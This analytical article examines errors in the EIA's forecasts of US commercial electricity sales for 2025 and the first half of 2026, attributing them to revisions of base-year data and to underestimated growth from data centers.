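EIA's April 2025 forecast of that year's sales was 36 billion kWh, or 2.4%, too low. That error is large compared with the 3.6% by which sales grew in 2025. EIA expected sales to grow by 33 billion kWh, and they grew by 52 billion, which accounts for 19 billion kWh of the error. The other 17 billion came from the forecast's starting figure for 2024, which was too low. EIA's June 2024 forecast of 1% growth in 2025 was even further off.

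The November 2025 forecast matched the preliminary figure for 2025, 1,493.5 billion kWh, to the first decimal place. This was partly luck, because the forecast was too low for the first half of the year and too high for the third quarter. Its entire full-year error came from the later revision of the data.

EIA was much more accurate for all customers combined than for any one sector:

| Sales in 2025, billion kWh | April 2025 forecast | Preliminary figure | Error |
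|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1,467 | 1,493 | −26 |
| Industrial | 1,059 | 1,042 | +17 |
| Residential | 1,527 | 1,515 | +12 |
| All sectors, including transportation | 4,060 | 4,058 | +2 |

The forecast of total electricity demand was off by less than 0.1%, although EIA's November 2026 revision makes it look somewhat too low. Overestimates for homes and industry cancelled out the underestimate for commercial customers, so an accurate total is poor evidence that the commercial forecast is accurate. Sellers may have reported some large customers as commercial that EIA had expected to be industrial, which would cause opposite errors in the two sectors without changing the total. EIA could also have expected too much demand from factories and too little from data centers. The residential error must have another cause, such as weather.

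### Errors in forecasts of 2026 sales

The first half of 2026 is another test of forecast accuracy. Applying 3.3% growth to the preliminary 2025 data gives commercial sales of about 739 billion kWh for those six months.

| Edition | Forecast for the first half of 2026, billion kWh | Error, billion kWh |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 732 | −7 |
| December 2025 | 723 | −16 |
| January 2026 | 720 | −19 |
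| February 2026 | 721 | −18 |
| March 2026 | 728 | −11 |
| May 2026 | 731 | −8 |

All of these forecasts were also too low. EIA's January edition was 2.5% too low, even though the period had already begun. About a quarter of the February edition's error came from its 2025 base, because EIA later raised its figure for the first half of 2025 by 4.5 billion kWh. The rest came from underestimating growth, as EIA expected sales to rise by 1.4%, less than half the actual rate.

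The December cut made EIA's Texas forecast more accurate but its national forecast less accurate. Outside the West South Central division, which includes Texas, EIA forecast first-half sales of about 607 billion kWh both before and after the cut. By July, its estimate for those same states was 620 billion, about 13 billion higher. In the November forecast, an overestimate for West South Central had offset about half of this shortfall. The cut removed that overestimate, leaving the national forecast too low by the full shortfall.

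The April 2025 forecast for 2026 was 65 billion kWh below the November 2026 forecast, a difference of 4.2%. The difference has three parts:

17 billion (2024 data) + 19 billion (growth in 2025) + 29 billion (growth in 2026) = 65 billion kWh

About a quarter of it was therefore missing from the historical data, and better forecasts of data center construction would not have removed that part.

These comparisons cover only two years, both with fast growth in data centers, so they do not show that EIA's commercial forecasts are always too low. The West South Central forecast of November 2025 was clearly too high. Given how EIA builds the forecast, it seems most likely to overestimate sales where it relies on a grid operator's projections of large loads, and to underestimate them where it estimates new demand with equations based on past sales. But a slump in data center construction could lead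 it to overestimate sales outside Texas too.

The main uncertainty in the 2026 figure is now how much the data will be revised. EIA had recorded or estimated most of the year's sales by November, and its November 2025 forecast for that year missed only because of a later revision. The annual survey raised commercial sales by 2.4% for 2023 and 1.2% for 2024, and the apparent revision for 2025 was 0.6%. An increase like either of the last two would add 10 billion to 18 billion kWh to the 2026 figure in the autumn of 2027. A warm December would subtract a few billion kWh at most.

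The forecast for 2027 is less certain. The April 2025 forecast for 2026 was off by 4.2%. The same percentage error on 2027 sales of 1,600 billion kWh would be about 67 billion kWh, which is more than the growth EIA expects that year.

In the edition due on 8 December 2026, the figure for commercial sales in 2025 will be as important as the forecast for 2026. Any change in the 2026 forecast reflects a change in forecast growth if the 2025 figure is still 1,503 billion kWh, but it could be only another correction to the starting point if the EIA has revised that figure again.
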